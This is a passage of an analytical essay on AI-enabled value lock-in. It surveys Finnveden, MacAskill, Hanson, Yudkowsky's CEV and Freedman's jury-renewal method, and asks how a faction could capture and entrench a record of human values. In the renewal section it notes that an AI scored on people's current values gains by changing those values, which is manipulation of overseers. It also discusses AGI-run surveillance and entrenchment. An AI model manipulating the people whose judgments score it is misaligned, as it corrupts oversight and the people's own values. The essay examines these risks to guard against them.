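A faction that has captured the snapshot gains little if the next government can discard it. To keep what it has won, the faction must entrench its decision, which means making it harder to reverse than it was to adopt. Rulers have usually been bad at this. The pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of every Egyptian god except one and promised, in the names he gave his monuments, that they would last for ever. After his death the old religion gradually came back, and people demolished many of the monuments.

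Constitutions also tend to be short-lived. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, finds that only half last more than nine years. If the risk of collapse were the same every year, it would be about 7.4%, and one constitution in 2,200 would last a century. The real risk varies a lot, and America's constitution has lasted more than two centuries. But to have an even chance of lasting a million years, an arrangement would need an average yearly risk of no more than about one in 1.4 million.

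Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make such low risks possible. By AGI they mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They trace past failures to foreign interference, the ageing and death of rulers, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion from within. They think an institution run by AGI could remove or survive all four.

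### Preserving, pursuing and protecting values

The institution has to preserve its values in enough detail to settle questions that nobody has asked yet. Writing can't do this, because no one can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. The institution could instead store a mind that can answer, such as a computer copy of a human brain, or an AI that had spent a long time learning from the founders how their values apply to unusual cases. When a hard question came up, the institution would start a fresh copy and ask it.

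Keeping that mind intact is mostly an engineering problem, since independent copies can protect it as they would an archive. Running it without errors is also practical. The extra hardware needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so squaring the number of steps only doubles it.

Storing values doesn't make anyone pursue them, so the argument assumes that developers can solve alignment, which they have not yet done. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. The AI doesn't have to be smarter than people, it can be slow and expensive because the institution can ban competing systems, and its values need only be close to the founders'.

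Even an aligned AI's values might drift as it learns about the world, so the institution would keep resetting its systems to a tested state. For an important decision, it could give several fresh copies the evidence in different orders and compare their answers. Copies that knew less could question copies that knew more. If an argument kept causing the copies to disagree, the institution could stop its AIs from hearing it, and in the extreme it could halt philosophy or technological progress altogether. By preventing scrutiny, the institution could preserve values that would not withstand it.

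Protecting the institution from everyone else requires the largest assumption, which is that one government or alliance already dominates the world militarily and economically. Loyal AIs would then do every essential job, so the institution could ignore strikes and would not have to fear human generals. It could even assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting hardware roughly comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would cost some $700 trillion a year, about seven times what the world then produced. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be 7% of that output. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that this much surveillance would be needed, because the institution mainly has to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or escaping into space.

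Natural disasters matter less than one might expect. Toby Ord put the risk that they destroy human civilisation at about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, civilisation would have a 37% chance of surviving a million years. An AI civilisation should do better, because asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by blocking sunlight, and machines can run on nuclear power.

Finnveden and colleagues think their arguments about preserving and protecting values are solid. They are less sure about their argument on pursuing those values, because they know of no argument that rules out every source of drift. They argue that lock-in is feasible but say little about whether anyone will attempt it. If careful moral reflection led all minds to similar conclusions, only institutions that refused to reflect could keep different values for ever.

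Capturing the snapshot lets a faction choose which values to preserve, but it doesn't give the faction aligned AI or a dominant institution. Without those, other powers can ignore the snapshot.

### From ten years to a million

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks societies' values have become entrenched before. His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) compares societies to molten glass, which can take many shapes while hot but is much harder to change once it cools. His main example is ancient China, where many schools of thought competed during a long period of war. The Qin dynasty tried and failed to lock in Legalism, a doctrine of strict law and state power. The Han dynasty then succeeded with Confucianism, which had been fairly obscure until then and, on MacAskill's account, stayed influential for over a thousand years.

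Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a review on an academic blog, lists this pattern of early flexibility and later rigidity among the book's contentious claims. We can't judge from one success how often such attempts work. Confucian teaching also changed a good deal over those centuries, so the Han emperors would not have recognised everything later scholars taught as Confucian.

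MacAskill's later essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) adds that a ruler doesn't need permanent control at the start. For example, the leaders of a world government could secure their power for ten years and use that time to find a way to secure it for another twenty, then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether the leaders stay in power depends on how quickly their risk of losing it falls. If each period is twice as long as the last and the leaders have a 90% chance of keeping power through each one, they need 17 periods to pass a million years, and their chance of surviving them all is 17%. But if their chance of losing power starts at 10% and halves each period, they have about an 81% chance of never losing it. So their risk per period must keep falling, even though the periods get longer.

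The essay also describes technologies that would make control easier. With the ability to copy people, Stalin could have filled the army and the police with copies of himself. Rulers who could design the next generation might give everyone values that supported the regime, and then they would hardly need surveillance. People born too late to take part in a snapshot are the most likely to want it reopened, and their designers could make sure they never wanted that.

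Entrenching values does not strictly require a single world power either. MacAskill suggests that two countries could permanently bind themselves to a treaty if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty. Rival factions might use the same method to divide the future between them and exclude everyone else.

### The same protection for a captured record

*Persistent Path-Dependence* describes how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent. The power would align an AGI with the text, give it the means to enforce it, and store copies of the AGI in many places. It would periodically reload the original AGI to check that later versions still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

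This procedure does not depend on how the text was produced. If a faction put 320 million false respondents into a snapshot, the original AGI would have learned its values from their answers too. If a later version discovered the fraud and began to disregard those answers, the original would judge that it had departed from the agreed values, unless the founders had told the original to care about fraud. The institution would then reset the later version, the only system that had noticed the fraud.

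Something similar happened in England, with cruder methods. Mary I used the crown's powers of enforcement to burn Protestants at the stake and make everyone attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I used the same powers to execute Catholics and outlaw the Mass.

Stronger protection can preserve a captured record as effectively as a fair one. If a faction has a 30% chance of capturing the snapshot, and any record has a 50% chance of lasting a century, the chance of ending the century under a fair record is 35%, and under a captured one 15%. Raising every record's chance of survival to 99% roughly doubles both figures, to 69% and 30%, but leaves the odds at seven to three in favor of a fair record.

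With a 30% chance of capture, making the record is still a good bet if a captured record would do less than about 2.3 times as much harm as a fair one would do good, compared with having no record. But the chance of capture isn't fixed. A more durable record is worth more to the faction that captures it, so factions will spend more on trying.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest designing an institution so that only a few approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection, can change it. This could keep a fair snapshot open to correction, but a faction that had captured the organiser would choose which processes to approve.

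### Who wants entrenchment, and when

Constitutional history gives some idea of who would try this, because a constitution with a strong court also puts certain decisions beyond the reach of later majorities. Hirschl (2004) argues in *The Political Origins of the New Constitutionalism* that ruling groups hand power to courts when they can still write the rules but expect to lose influence to people they could once ignore. The judges can overrule them, but these groups expect the courts to share their outlook. He calls this strategy "hegemonic preservation".

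The politicians need allies, usually business leaders who want property rights protected and judges who want more influence. Hirschl expects politicians to use this strategy where the public trusts the courts, the ruling groups control judicial appointments, and past judgments have suited those groups. In 1994 Mexico's long-governing party, the PRI, strengthened the supreme court and changed how its judges were appointed. Hirschl sees this as a calculated attempt to lock in the party's influence over the courts before its opponents, who won the presidency in 2000, could take control.

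Ginsburg, in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, explains strong courts as insurance. Parties that write a constitution without knowing who will win the next election all have reason to want a court that protects the loser, and the greater the uncertainty, the stronger the court should be. Three Asian countries that became democracies at about the same time fit this well:

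| Country | Who shaped the new constitution | Resulting court |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Three parties of roughly equal strength | Relatively strong |
| Mongolia | A strong former Communist party that could not dictate terms | In between |
| Taiwan | One dominant party | Relatively weak |

Hirschl accepts this account for new democracies but thinks it fails in countries where no regime has fallen. Leading members of both the governing party and the main opposition supported Israel's 1992 reform, so fear of losing the next election can't fully explain it. He argues that a secular elite in several parties was protecting its way of life.

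In *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?*, Ginsburg and Versteeg later compared rival explanations using data on 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. They report that domestic electoral politics drives adoption, and found no general evidence that ideas or international norms do. This finding favours Ginsburg's account, but it also fits Hirschl's doubts about high-minded motives, and it doesn't settle what happened in Israel.

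The two theories differ mainly in what they predict a snapshot would contain. Rivals who can't tell which of them will lose should want protections that any of them might need, such as freedom of worship. A group that knows it is declining should want its own preferences recorded in detail, and soon. An organiser therefore has reason to be wary when the keenest supporters of an early, rigid cutoff are people whose views are losing ground.

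Both theories also predict that a party confident of winning again will leave policy open to change, as in Japan, where one party governed almost without a break for four decades and judges had less independence. That prediction may not hold for a permanent snapshot, because even a party that feels safe about the next few elections can hardly feel safe about the next thousand years.

### Text, amendment and interpretation

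Chile's 1980 constitution, introduced by General Augusto Pinochet's military government, shows how far opponents can change an entrenched text and how hard it can be to replace. *Jaime Guzmán, Gremialismo, and the Ideological Origins of the 1980 Constitution* (Castro, 2022) traces its central ideas to a conservative movement that Guzmán had led since 1967. These included a "protected democracy" and a state that leaves most tasks to private bodies. The movement had its programme ready years before it had any chance to entrench it.

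Pinochet lost a vote on extending his rule in 1988. *The Constitution-Building Process in Chile* (Montes and Vial, 2005) reports that elites bargained over the constitution behind closed doors the next year, and that voters approved the result in a plebiscite. *If You Can Fix It, Why Replace it?* counts 43 amendments since democracy returned, in response to a claim that the constitution's rigid rules allow only symbolic change. It argues that Chileans should be proud to have built a working democracy on a text designed for military supervision.

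Amendments to Chile's constitution could not change who had written it. In 2020 Chileans voted to replace it, but they rejected a draft from a largely left-wing convention in 2022 and one from a largely right-wing council in 2023, so the old text stayed in force. Whoever gets a text in place first has this advantage. If 60% of people want to change a record, but half of them want to move it one way and half the other, each version has only 30% support.

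The text can still be changed through ordinary politics. In August 2026 President José Antonio Kast presented a constitutional amendment to create new powers against organised crime and terrorism. According to Latorre (2026), in *Kast presenta en La Moneda su reforma constitucional sobre seguridad*, this reopened a debate the right had preferred to leave alone since the failed drafts. Human Rights Watch's *Chile* (2026) urged Congress to reject a Kast amendment as a threat to a broad range of rights.

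The power to interpret a constitution is separate from the power to amend it. That same month, without changing the constitution's text, Chile's Constitutional Court struck down parts of Kast's large reform package that would have weakened environmental safeguards, according to El Ciudadano's *Chilean Constitutional Court Strikes Down Key Provisions of Kast's Mega-Reform* (2026).

If a snapshot had no amendment procedure, the only way to change anything would be to reinterpret it, so every faction would try to control the custodian. The custodian would be especially powerful under the design that Finnveden and colleagues favour for complicated values, in which one central source interprets the values and the other AIs are checked only for their loyalty to it. A faction that took over the interpreter could reverse what the record meant in practice, while every stored copy still matched its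 original hash. It might not need to tamper with the stored mind, because whoever writes the summary of a dispute influences the answer. Finnveden and colleagues suggest using several interpreters that settle their differences before anyone acts, but this helps only if different people control the interpreters.

### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson disputed MacAskill's account in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He thinks MacAskill mixes up two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power could take over the world and forbid change, or long competition among many groups could leave only the values that compete best.

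Hanson doubts that the kind of takeover MacAskill describes will happen. He argues that immortality brings neither dominance nor stable values. It is easy to imagine a world of immortals who compete with one another. Cities, firms and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal, and even immortal software stops working properly over time. He thinks only a sudden leap by a single AI could produce such a takeover, and he considers that leap unlikely. Even then, he expects the winner to meet competing alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

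The point about firms and cities is weaker than it looks, because they rely on people who die, retire and have aims of their own. An institution that could reload its founders would have a remedy no city has had. Software rot is a better comparison. Programs fail because everything around them changes, and a mind stored in 2030 might likewise struggle to understand the world in 2300. Finnveden and colleagues would answer that the institution could stop the world from changing, but that would require the dominance that Hanson doubts anyone will achieve. The objection about aliens still allows for a billion years under the wrong values, which is long enough to worry about.

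MacAskill wants institutions strong enough to slow change and limit competition between cultures while people work out what is good. Hanson's most important objection is that institutions that powerful could impose a lock-in themselves, probably much sooner than competition would. He suspects that many people like MacAskill's idea because they fear their own values would lose an open contest. A snapshot needs the same kind of power to enforce it, so his objection applies equally to a snapshot.

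MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, calls committing now to one vision of the future a great mistake, but he argues that leaving everything to competition isn't neutral. Cultures spread partly through migration, high birth rates and conquest, none of which makes them right, and ideologies that produce the strongest armies could eventually suppress the rest. If nobody takes a snapshot, the advantage goes to whoever is best placed to change values later, which might be a state with a powerful army or a company whose chatbot talks to a billion people.

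Without a snapshot, a faction's advantage is less secure because rivals can recover, but only while the competition continues. A faction that had gained enough power through persuasion or force could impose its own freeze, on a date that suited it and without warning. An organiser who declines to take a snapshot cannot stop a later winner from taking one.

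## Designs that leave less to win

An organiser who goes ahead with a snapshot could try to make winning it less valuable. Most of the safeguards described so far, such as strategyproof rules and independent custodians, each protect one part of the process, and a faction can respond by attacking another. If there is less to gain from winning, factions have less reason to attack any part.

### Extrapolation

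Yudkowsky based part of his case for CEV on a thought experiment in which al-Qaeda has programmers skilled enough to build a superintelligence that does what they intend, and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They might ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he would ignore it. They need advice that could save him from errors he can't see, and their best argument for it is that he would want them to follow the same advice.

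Yudkowsky thinks the programmers would tell him not to trust his present opinions, and to have the AI work out what he would want if he knew more and thought better. They would also tell him to include everyone, since he would never agree to include only Muslims. Because Muslims are only about a quarter of the world's people, the programmers would want the AI to extrapolate far enough for everyone else to accept Islam, which they expect would happen. Yudkowsky doesn't expect that, but he would give them the same advice, so both sides arrive at the same design.

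The agreement depends on each side thinking it may turn out to be right. In the Tullock contest, two equal factions fighting over a permanent prize each end up with a quarter of its value, after subtracting the resources they use in the fight. Each should therefore prefer extrapolation if it thinks extrapolation has more than a one in four chance of favoring its values. Two religions that were each 80% sure of being right would both accept, although at least one must be overconfident.

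If the AI then announced which religion would prevail, followers of the other would expect nothing from extrapolation and a quarter of the prize from a fight. Arbital makes a similar point with two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. They can agree to let an AI settle the question by sound statistical reasoning, but agreeing is easier before the AI has answered. Keeping the result secret is also dangerous, because a flaw in the method could lead to disaster without warning. One compromise is to let a single person see the result and either approve it or stop the project, telling the programmers nothing else.

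The argument also doesn't cover people who have no doubts about themselves. Yudkowsky set aside projects whose leaders simply want to own the world, and projects too reckless to fear a mistake. He thought the others would probably admit, as he did, that they didn't know whether they had anything to fight over, and could agree not to care until they found out.

CEV's designers would still have to choose a first method of extrapolation. CEV would use that method to find out which method people would prefer, and then replace itself. Different first methods might all lead to the same final one, or each might lead to a different one that people extrapolated in that way would endorse. Yudkowsky allowed for both possibilities and conceded that handing the decision to humanity is itself a decision. If the final method does depend on the first, a faction could determine the final method by choosing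 the first, using mathematical details that few outsiders would notice.

Extrapolation leaves less to win mainly by requiring people's wishes to agree before the AI acts. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, settled wish held by 10% of people might cancel a weak, confused one held by 60%, and that preventing something should take less agreement than making it happen. Arbital notes that an animal-rights group would then have less need to seize control, because few people would strongly want to hurt animals. But in the same document, Yudkowsky worried that people would find such limits hard to remove later, and that a broad enough agreement might need the power to rewrite all the rules. He considered it a real possibility that a selfish 80% would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. If the rules allow that, a large bloc has as much to win as before.

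An AI that corrected people's false beliefs would undo much of a dishonest campaign, though it might still be misled by arguments that are convincing but wrong. Extrapolation does not protect against copied minds or a biased sampling frame, and it makes whoever runs it very powerful. Arbital also advises against trying CEV with the first advanced AI, because CEV is so difficult. If a snapshot were taken before AI far exceeds human ability, it could not be safely extrapolated for years.

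### Recording disagreement

An organiser could instead record how many people hold each view and have AI systems give each view influence in proportion to its support. Suppose a permanent victory is worth 333 to a faction, as in the earlier example, and a campaign raises support for the faction's view from 48% to 52%.

| Recorded support | Value to the faction under majority rule | Value under proportional influence |
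|---|---|---|
| 48% | 0 | 160 |
| 52% | 333 | 173 |

Under majority rule, a campaign that costs 50 is worth running because it gains 333. Under proportional influence it gains only 13, so the faction would do better not to run it. Proportional influence also makes false respondents less useful. In a world of 8 billion people, adding 320 million of them raises a view from 48% to 50%, which gains it 2 percentage points of influence instead of all of it. But proportional influence doesn't stop an attacker who can add false respondents without limit. At five cents each, about 34 billion of them would cost $1.7 billion and raise the view's share from 48% to 90%.

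In theory, sharing a prize doesn't always reduce spending. The Tullock contest is a lottery in which a faction that does 60% of the spending has a 60% chance of winning everything. If the faction received 60% of the prize for certain, its average gain would be the same, so the model predicts the same spending. In *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020) ran a laboratory experiment comparing both arrangements with a contest that the best performer always wins. Effort was highest when the best performer took everything. In a working-paper version, Sheremeta, Masters and Cason (2012) report that people also spent more in the lottery than when they shared the prize, contrary to the model's prediction.

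But a shared prize can attract more contestants. *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010) found that a shared prize drew more entrants than a winner-take-all prize and raised their total achievement, because weaker contestants had less reason to stay out. An organiser who recorded the spread of views might therefore face more factions, including small ones that would not have tried to win a majority.

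The record also has to capture the disagreement accurately. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) shows that the pairwise comparisons common in AI training can miss it. Suppose half the population ranks three options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pairwise vote is a tie. The votes are also tied if people are spread evenly over all six possible rankings, so an organiser who collected only pairwise votes could not tell a population split into two opposing camps from one with no camps.

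*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how even accurate totals can hide differences between groups. If 80% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size support a view, an AI that attributes 50% support to each gets the total right but both groups wrong. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that inequality shapes what people believe, so copying the existing spread of opinion can reproduce old exclusions while looking neutral.

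AI systems may also lose the spread of opinion in a record when they use it. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) examined cases from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions. In 56.8% of them, no answer had more than 60% support, yet language models tended to put too much weight on one answer. A different prompting method reduced this error. If a custodian's AI had the same tendency, it would turn a proportional record back into a winner-take-all one.

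### Dividing influence and requiring agreement

Even a perfect record of people's values wouldn't settle how an AI should act when they disagree. An and Du describe methods that store a range of preferences instead of a single score, but note that this leaves open what aligning an AI to "the people" means. Different regions could follow different rules, or delegates for each view could bargain, as in the parliamentary model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed for people unsure which moral theory is right.

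The bargaining depends on what happens if talks fail. In Bostrom's original version, a random draw then makes one delegate dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives enormous power to anyone who truly wants others to suffer. Suppose such people are 1% of the population, and the hell they would create is 100 times as bad as an ordinary good future is good. For everyone else, the draw is worth

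$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

which is worse than getting nothing. The 1% could therefore demand all the resources in return for not carrying out their wish. In a 2023 addition to Arbital, Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out a random dictator as the fallback. A faction that wrote the fallback could win a great deal without changing anyone's recorded views.

Giving each person control over their own life would divide the prize further. Yudkowsky rejected this as a starting rule because the programmers would have to be right the first time about what counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another. He argued that people could later move from a collective system to an individual one, but not back again.

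A more cautious organiser could record only the views that every group supports. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes one simple rule, from a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, that scores each statement by its support in the group that likes it least. Suppose a view has 70% support in one group and 26% in another of equal size, or 48% overall. Under majority rule, a faction that wants the view recorded has to persuade just over 2% of the population. If the organiser requires 70% support in each group, the faction has to persuade 44% of the second group, or 22% of the population.

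Blocking a statement is much easier. If 75% of each group supports it, opponents need to change the minds of just over 5% of one group. Requiring support from every group protects minorities, but it also gives small groups a veto and leaves the most disputed questions to the custodian, as does the scoring behind Anthropic's publicly written constitution.

Community Notes, a feature on the social network X, provides some evidence on how well such rules withstand manipulation. Users write notes that add context to posts, and X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports simulations with 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes. In these simulations, bad-faith raters could suppress helpful notes when they made up between 5% and 20% of all raters. The share needed was lowest when honest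 raters were polarised or biased.

Fabricating agreement is harder than fabricating many votes, but *Gaming Consensus* (2026) shows that a coordinated group can do it in the core of X's system. X has added other protections, some of them motivated by that research. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) points out that nobody has a formal account of what this kind of ranking guarantees. X can change its algorithm after an attack, but a permanent snapshot would keep whatever the attackers added or blocked.

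### Expiry and renewal

If a record of human values expires, people who lost the contest over it get another chance to shape what replaces it. *SIAI CV critique*, an early response to Yudkowsky's proposal, favored continuing interaction between an AI and humanity over a collective volition computed in advance. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes how developers could update an AI's values without retraining it from scratch. Freedman imagines that researchers at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College had built AI and given it the values of their time. If people used that AI today as widely as they use chatbots, it would hold back moral change.

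The method has three stages. First, a large group of people compare pairs of answers, and software finds a few scoring scales, called reward bases, that account for most of their differences. A short list of weights then describes each person. If two of the scales were care and respect for authority, one person might have weights of 1.2 and −0.4, and another 0.5 and 1.2. Second, when the AI faces a decision, it proposes several options, a "jury" of these personal models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Third, some years later, new people answer a selection of the original questions, and the software adds their weights to the pool of jurors. This update takes little work because the scales stay the same.

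Freedman also proposes a sliding window, in which jurors leave after a fixed number of rounds. Let w be the number of rounds that the jury covers, and δ the most that the population's values can move between rounds. The difference between the jury's values and the population's is then at most

$$\text{estimation error} + \text{sampling error} + \frac{(w-1)\,\delta}{2}$$

The last term arises because the average juror answered (w − 1)/2 rounds ago. A shorter window keeps the jury up to date, while a longer one usually reduces sampling error because it includes more people.

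The window also affects how much a faction gains by capturing one round. If support for its view is steady at 48% and the jury comes from a single round, the faction needs to gain 2 points to tie. If the jury covers ten rounds, it needs to gain 20 points in one round to tie, and the jurors it captures leave after ten more rounds. Persuasion that continues through every round eventually affects all the rounds in the window.

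Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with hand-chosen weights on six moral scales. Juries from different centuries usually preferred different answers about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. The voting rule mattered most when a jury mixed people from all three centuries. On gender equality, instant runoff usually picked the 16th-century jury's answer, while a Borda count usually picked the 20th-century jury's. These results illustrate how the method works, but they don't show how well it would follow real changes in values.

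Updating the jury can reintroduce the original corruption, because the people whose answers produce the new jurors will have lived with powerful AI. Freedman's method follows changes in values regardless of cause. In the earlier example, an AI scored on Bob's current values gained by changing them. An AI that gets new jurors every few years has a similar incentive, though it must wait longer to benefit. Freedman argues that a diverse jury makes it harder for an AI to exploit a flaw in the model of any one juror. This may protect the vote, but it doesn't stop the AI from influencing the people whose answers will produce the next jurors.

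In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a way to study this feedback. They trained language models on texts from each century since the 13th to stand in for people of the time. In one test, an AI learns from such a model, and the model is then trained on the AI's answers. They argue that merely following people's values tends to reinforce the status quo, and want AI to learn to anticipate moral progress. However, their scoring gives more weight to the values of later centuries. That makes sense for the abolition of slavery, but if AI damaged people's values after 2030, the damage would also count as progress.

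The effects of a captured first round can also persist through every renewal. The scales and the pool of questions come from that round, so if it left out the treatment of digital minds, later jurors might have no way to express a view on it. Freedman's error limit doesn't cover this, because it applies only to values measured on the original scales. The organiser could rebuild the scales and write new questions from time to time, but that would cost more and reopen the contest over the agenda.

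Renewal also leaves total spending unchanged in the simple Tullock model, and it reduces the stakes of the first contest only if the winner can lose the next one. If a faction used its control of AI systems to win every renewal, its first victory would be worth 333 to it, rather than the 37 that a single four-year term is worth.

### Delayed effect

An organiser could also take a snapshot now but have AI systems follow it only decades later. Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, studied rules that make it uncertain who will benefit, which discourages officials from serving themselves. Some theorists think making a rule permanent creates enough uncertainty, because nobody can predict their own interests far ahead. At the American constitutional convention, George Mason urged rich delegates to protect the poor, arguing that their own descendants would soon be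 in the lowest classes.

Vermeule doubts that permanence has this effect, because people who discount the future, or can foresee only the next few years, will still choose what benefits them soonest. Many delegates did pursue the short-term interests of their states. A delay removes those early benefits. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, for example, a change in congressional pay takes effect only after the next House election. A member who may lose that election can't be sure whether a pay rise will benefit them or a rival.

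The legal scholar Akhil Amar has suggested much longer delays for constitutional reforms, to make it harder for people to favour their own descendants. According to Election Law Blog, Ned Foley develops the idea in a draft article, which proposes a nonpartisan "Posterity College" to implement it.

The delay must apply to every decision, including later amendments. The American constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. Vermeule points out that this fixed date did not keep the legislators who passed the ban in 1807 from knowing exactly whom it would affect. Similarly, if a snapshot took effect in 2080 and an organiser could amend it in 2079, factions would wait until 2079 to fight over it.

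Delay reduces the prize most for impatient factions. At a discount rate of 3%, a permanent victory that begins in 50 years is worth about 76 today, compared with 333 if it began now. At 1%, it is worth about 608 instead of 1,000. If one faction discounts at 1% and its rival at 3%, the delay raises the patient faction's chance of winning from 75% to about 89%.

The uncertainty also disappears if a faction expects to survive and keep its aims. A member of Congress may lose an election, but a church or a state can plan for 50 years, and an AI system might do so with more confidence. Vermeule counts favouring allies and descendants as self-interest, so a faction whose successors will benefit has much the same motive as one that expects to benefit directly. A campaigner for animals doesn't need successors, because the animals will benefit no matter who is in power.

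A record that names the winning values also shows from the start who benefits. Delay works better for rules whose results nobody knows yet. Factions might agree now on the sampling frame and aggregation rule for a snapshot in 30 years, when none can be sure of a majority. But they would still have 30 years to change public opinion, and factions with growing support could guess which rules would suit them.

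Vermeule warns that hiding who will benefit can leave decision-makers poorly informed and less willing to act. A group that pays for a snapshot might lose interest if the snapshot took effect only after the group's members had died. The larger problem is that AI systems would have to follow something else in the meantime, just when powerful AI might be changing people's values. Whoever controlled those systems could also cancel the snapshot before it took effect.

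### Comparing and combining the designs

| Design | Effect on the prize | Levers it weakens | Levers it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | Makes the winner hard to predict | False claims and last-minute campaigns | Who counts, the first method and the custodian | Nobody yet knows how to do it safely |
| Recording disagreement | Gives small shifts small rewards, or requires support in every group | Campaigns and fraud that aim at a bare majority | Large-scale fraud, the choice of groups and the custodian | Leaves disputes open or gives small groups a veto |
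| Expiry and renewal | Divides one large contest into several | The choice of date and the capture of a single round | The original questions and scales, and persuasion between rounds | Repeated campaigns, and values that AI may have changed |
| Delayed effect | Makes victory worth less today | Deals that pay off quickly | Every lever, for patient factions | No protection during the delay |

Recording the spread of views works well with renewal, because a faction that captured one round would gain only a few points of influence, and others could win them back in a later round. A long delay would undercut renewal. If each record took effect after 50 years and lasted ten, people would always be bound to values at least 50 years old. A delay of a year or two would make that gap much shorter and still give auditors time to look for fraud before AI systems began to follow the record.

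## Whether a snapshot can be legitimate

Expiry dates and delays make a snapshot less worth capturing, but people who dislike it can still ask what right anyone had to impose it. A snapshot is legitimate if its makers had the right to bind people who disagree. Legitimacy is separate from whether the snapshot is accurate or good. If a polling company measured the world's values perfectly, nobody would have a duty to obey its report. A wise dictator might write better rules than any parliament and still have no right to enforce them.

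Arguments about AI often mix these questions. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Baum and Steingrüber (2025) compare letting the people affected choose an AI's values with leaving the choice to ethics experts. One argument for the democratic approach is that it would produce better values, but this fails if the experts know more. Another is that experts have no right to decide for everybody else, however much they know. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill asks how good the future will be and leaves open whether a great future also requires a just process.

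### Binding later generations

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789, Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living and that no generation can bind the next. He reasoned that generations have no more authority over each other than independent nations do, so anyone who enforces a dead generation's law does so by force and not by right.

Jefferson calculated how long a law could last. He took the French naturalist Buffon's table of the ages at which 23,994 people died, and imagined a society with that many births a year and the same lifespans. Half of its 348,417 people over 21 would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up and concluded that every constitution and every law expires after 19 years. People live longer now, so the same reasoning would give a term of very roughly 35 to 40 years.

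Jefferson did not think the next generation's power to repeal laws was equivalent to having those laws expire automatically. He argued that the people can't all assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery can stop a majority from getting its way. A law that lapses by itself ends without anyone having to win a vote. If a snapshot continued until repealed, a faction that controlled the custodian could keep it in force just by preventing agreement on a replacement.

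Thomas Paine made a similar case in *Rights of Man* (1791), against Edmund Burke's claim that the Parliament of 1688 had bound the English forever. But Paine's argument didn't require laws to expire after a fixed term. He thought old laws stay in force because living people could repeal them and haven't, which counts as consent.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply of February 1790, Madison argued that generations owe each other something. The living inherit land that the dead improved, and a debt taken on to repel an invasion also benefits people who aren't yet born. He would let the dead impose burdens no greater than the benefits they left. He also expected that if laws expired regularly, this would create factions that would not otherwise exist and set off violent struggles over property each time.

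Madison's hardest question for Jefferson was why a majority can bind a minority at all. He answered that majority rule rests on an earlier agreement that required everyone's consent, but people who grow up later never gave theirs. If only express consent counts, this year's majority has no more right to bind a new adult than a dead majority has. Madison saw no solution except tacit assent, treating people as having accepted a law if they live under it without objecting.

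This is a serious problem for Jefferson's rule, but it doesn't support making a snapshot permanent. Silence can count as assent only if objecting might change something. When nobody can amend a record, people who are happy with it and people who have given up both stay silent. Madison's accounting of what generations owe each other has a similar limit. A generation that made AI safe would leave its descendants an enormous benefit and could reasonably ask for something in return, but a permanent say over their decisions is a lot to ask.

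*C.S. Lewis on value lock-in* quotes *The Abolition of Man* (1943), in which Lewis argued that human power over nature is really power that some people have over others. He feared what would happen if a generation learned to design its descendants' values. Its planners, whom he called conditioners, would rule everyone born after them, and the last humans would have the least power of all. People can object to a bad law and work to change it, but conditioning could remove the wish to object, in which case even tacit assent would mean nothing.

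A worldwide vote would not remove this problem, because one generation would still be deciding for a far larger number of future people, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Finnveden and colleagues think AI could preserve values for a million years. If all 8 billion people now alive voted, and the population stayed the same size with lifespans of 80 years, 100 trillion people would be born over that period, or 12,500 for every voter.

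Lewis objected to only some kinds of moral education. In his comparison, parents who teach a standard they are also bound by are like old birds teaching young ones to fly, while Conditioners are more like poultry-keepers, who shape their birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. This distinction depends on his belief in an objective moral law, which many people reject. Even if he was right about that law, a snapshot would probably not satisfy him, because it records what people valued in one year, whether or not those values were correct.

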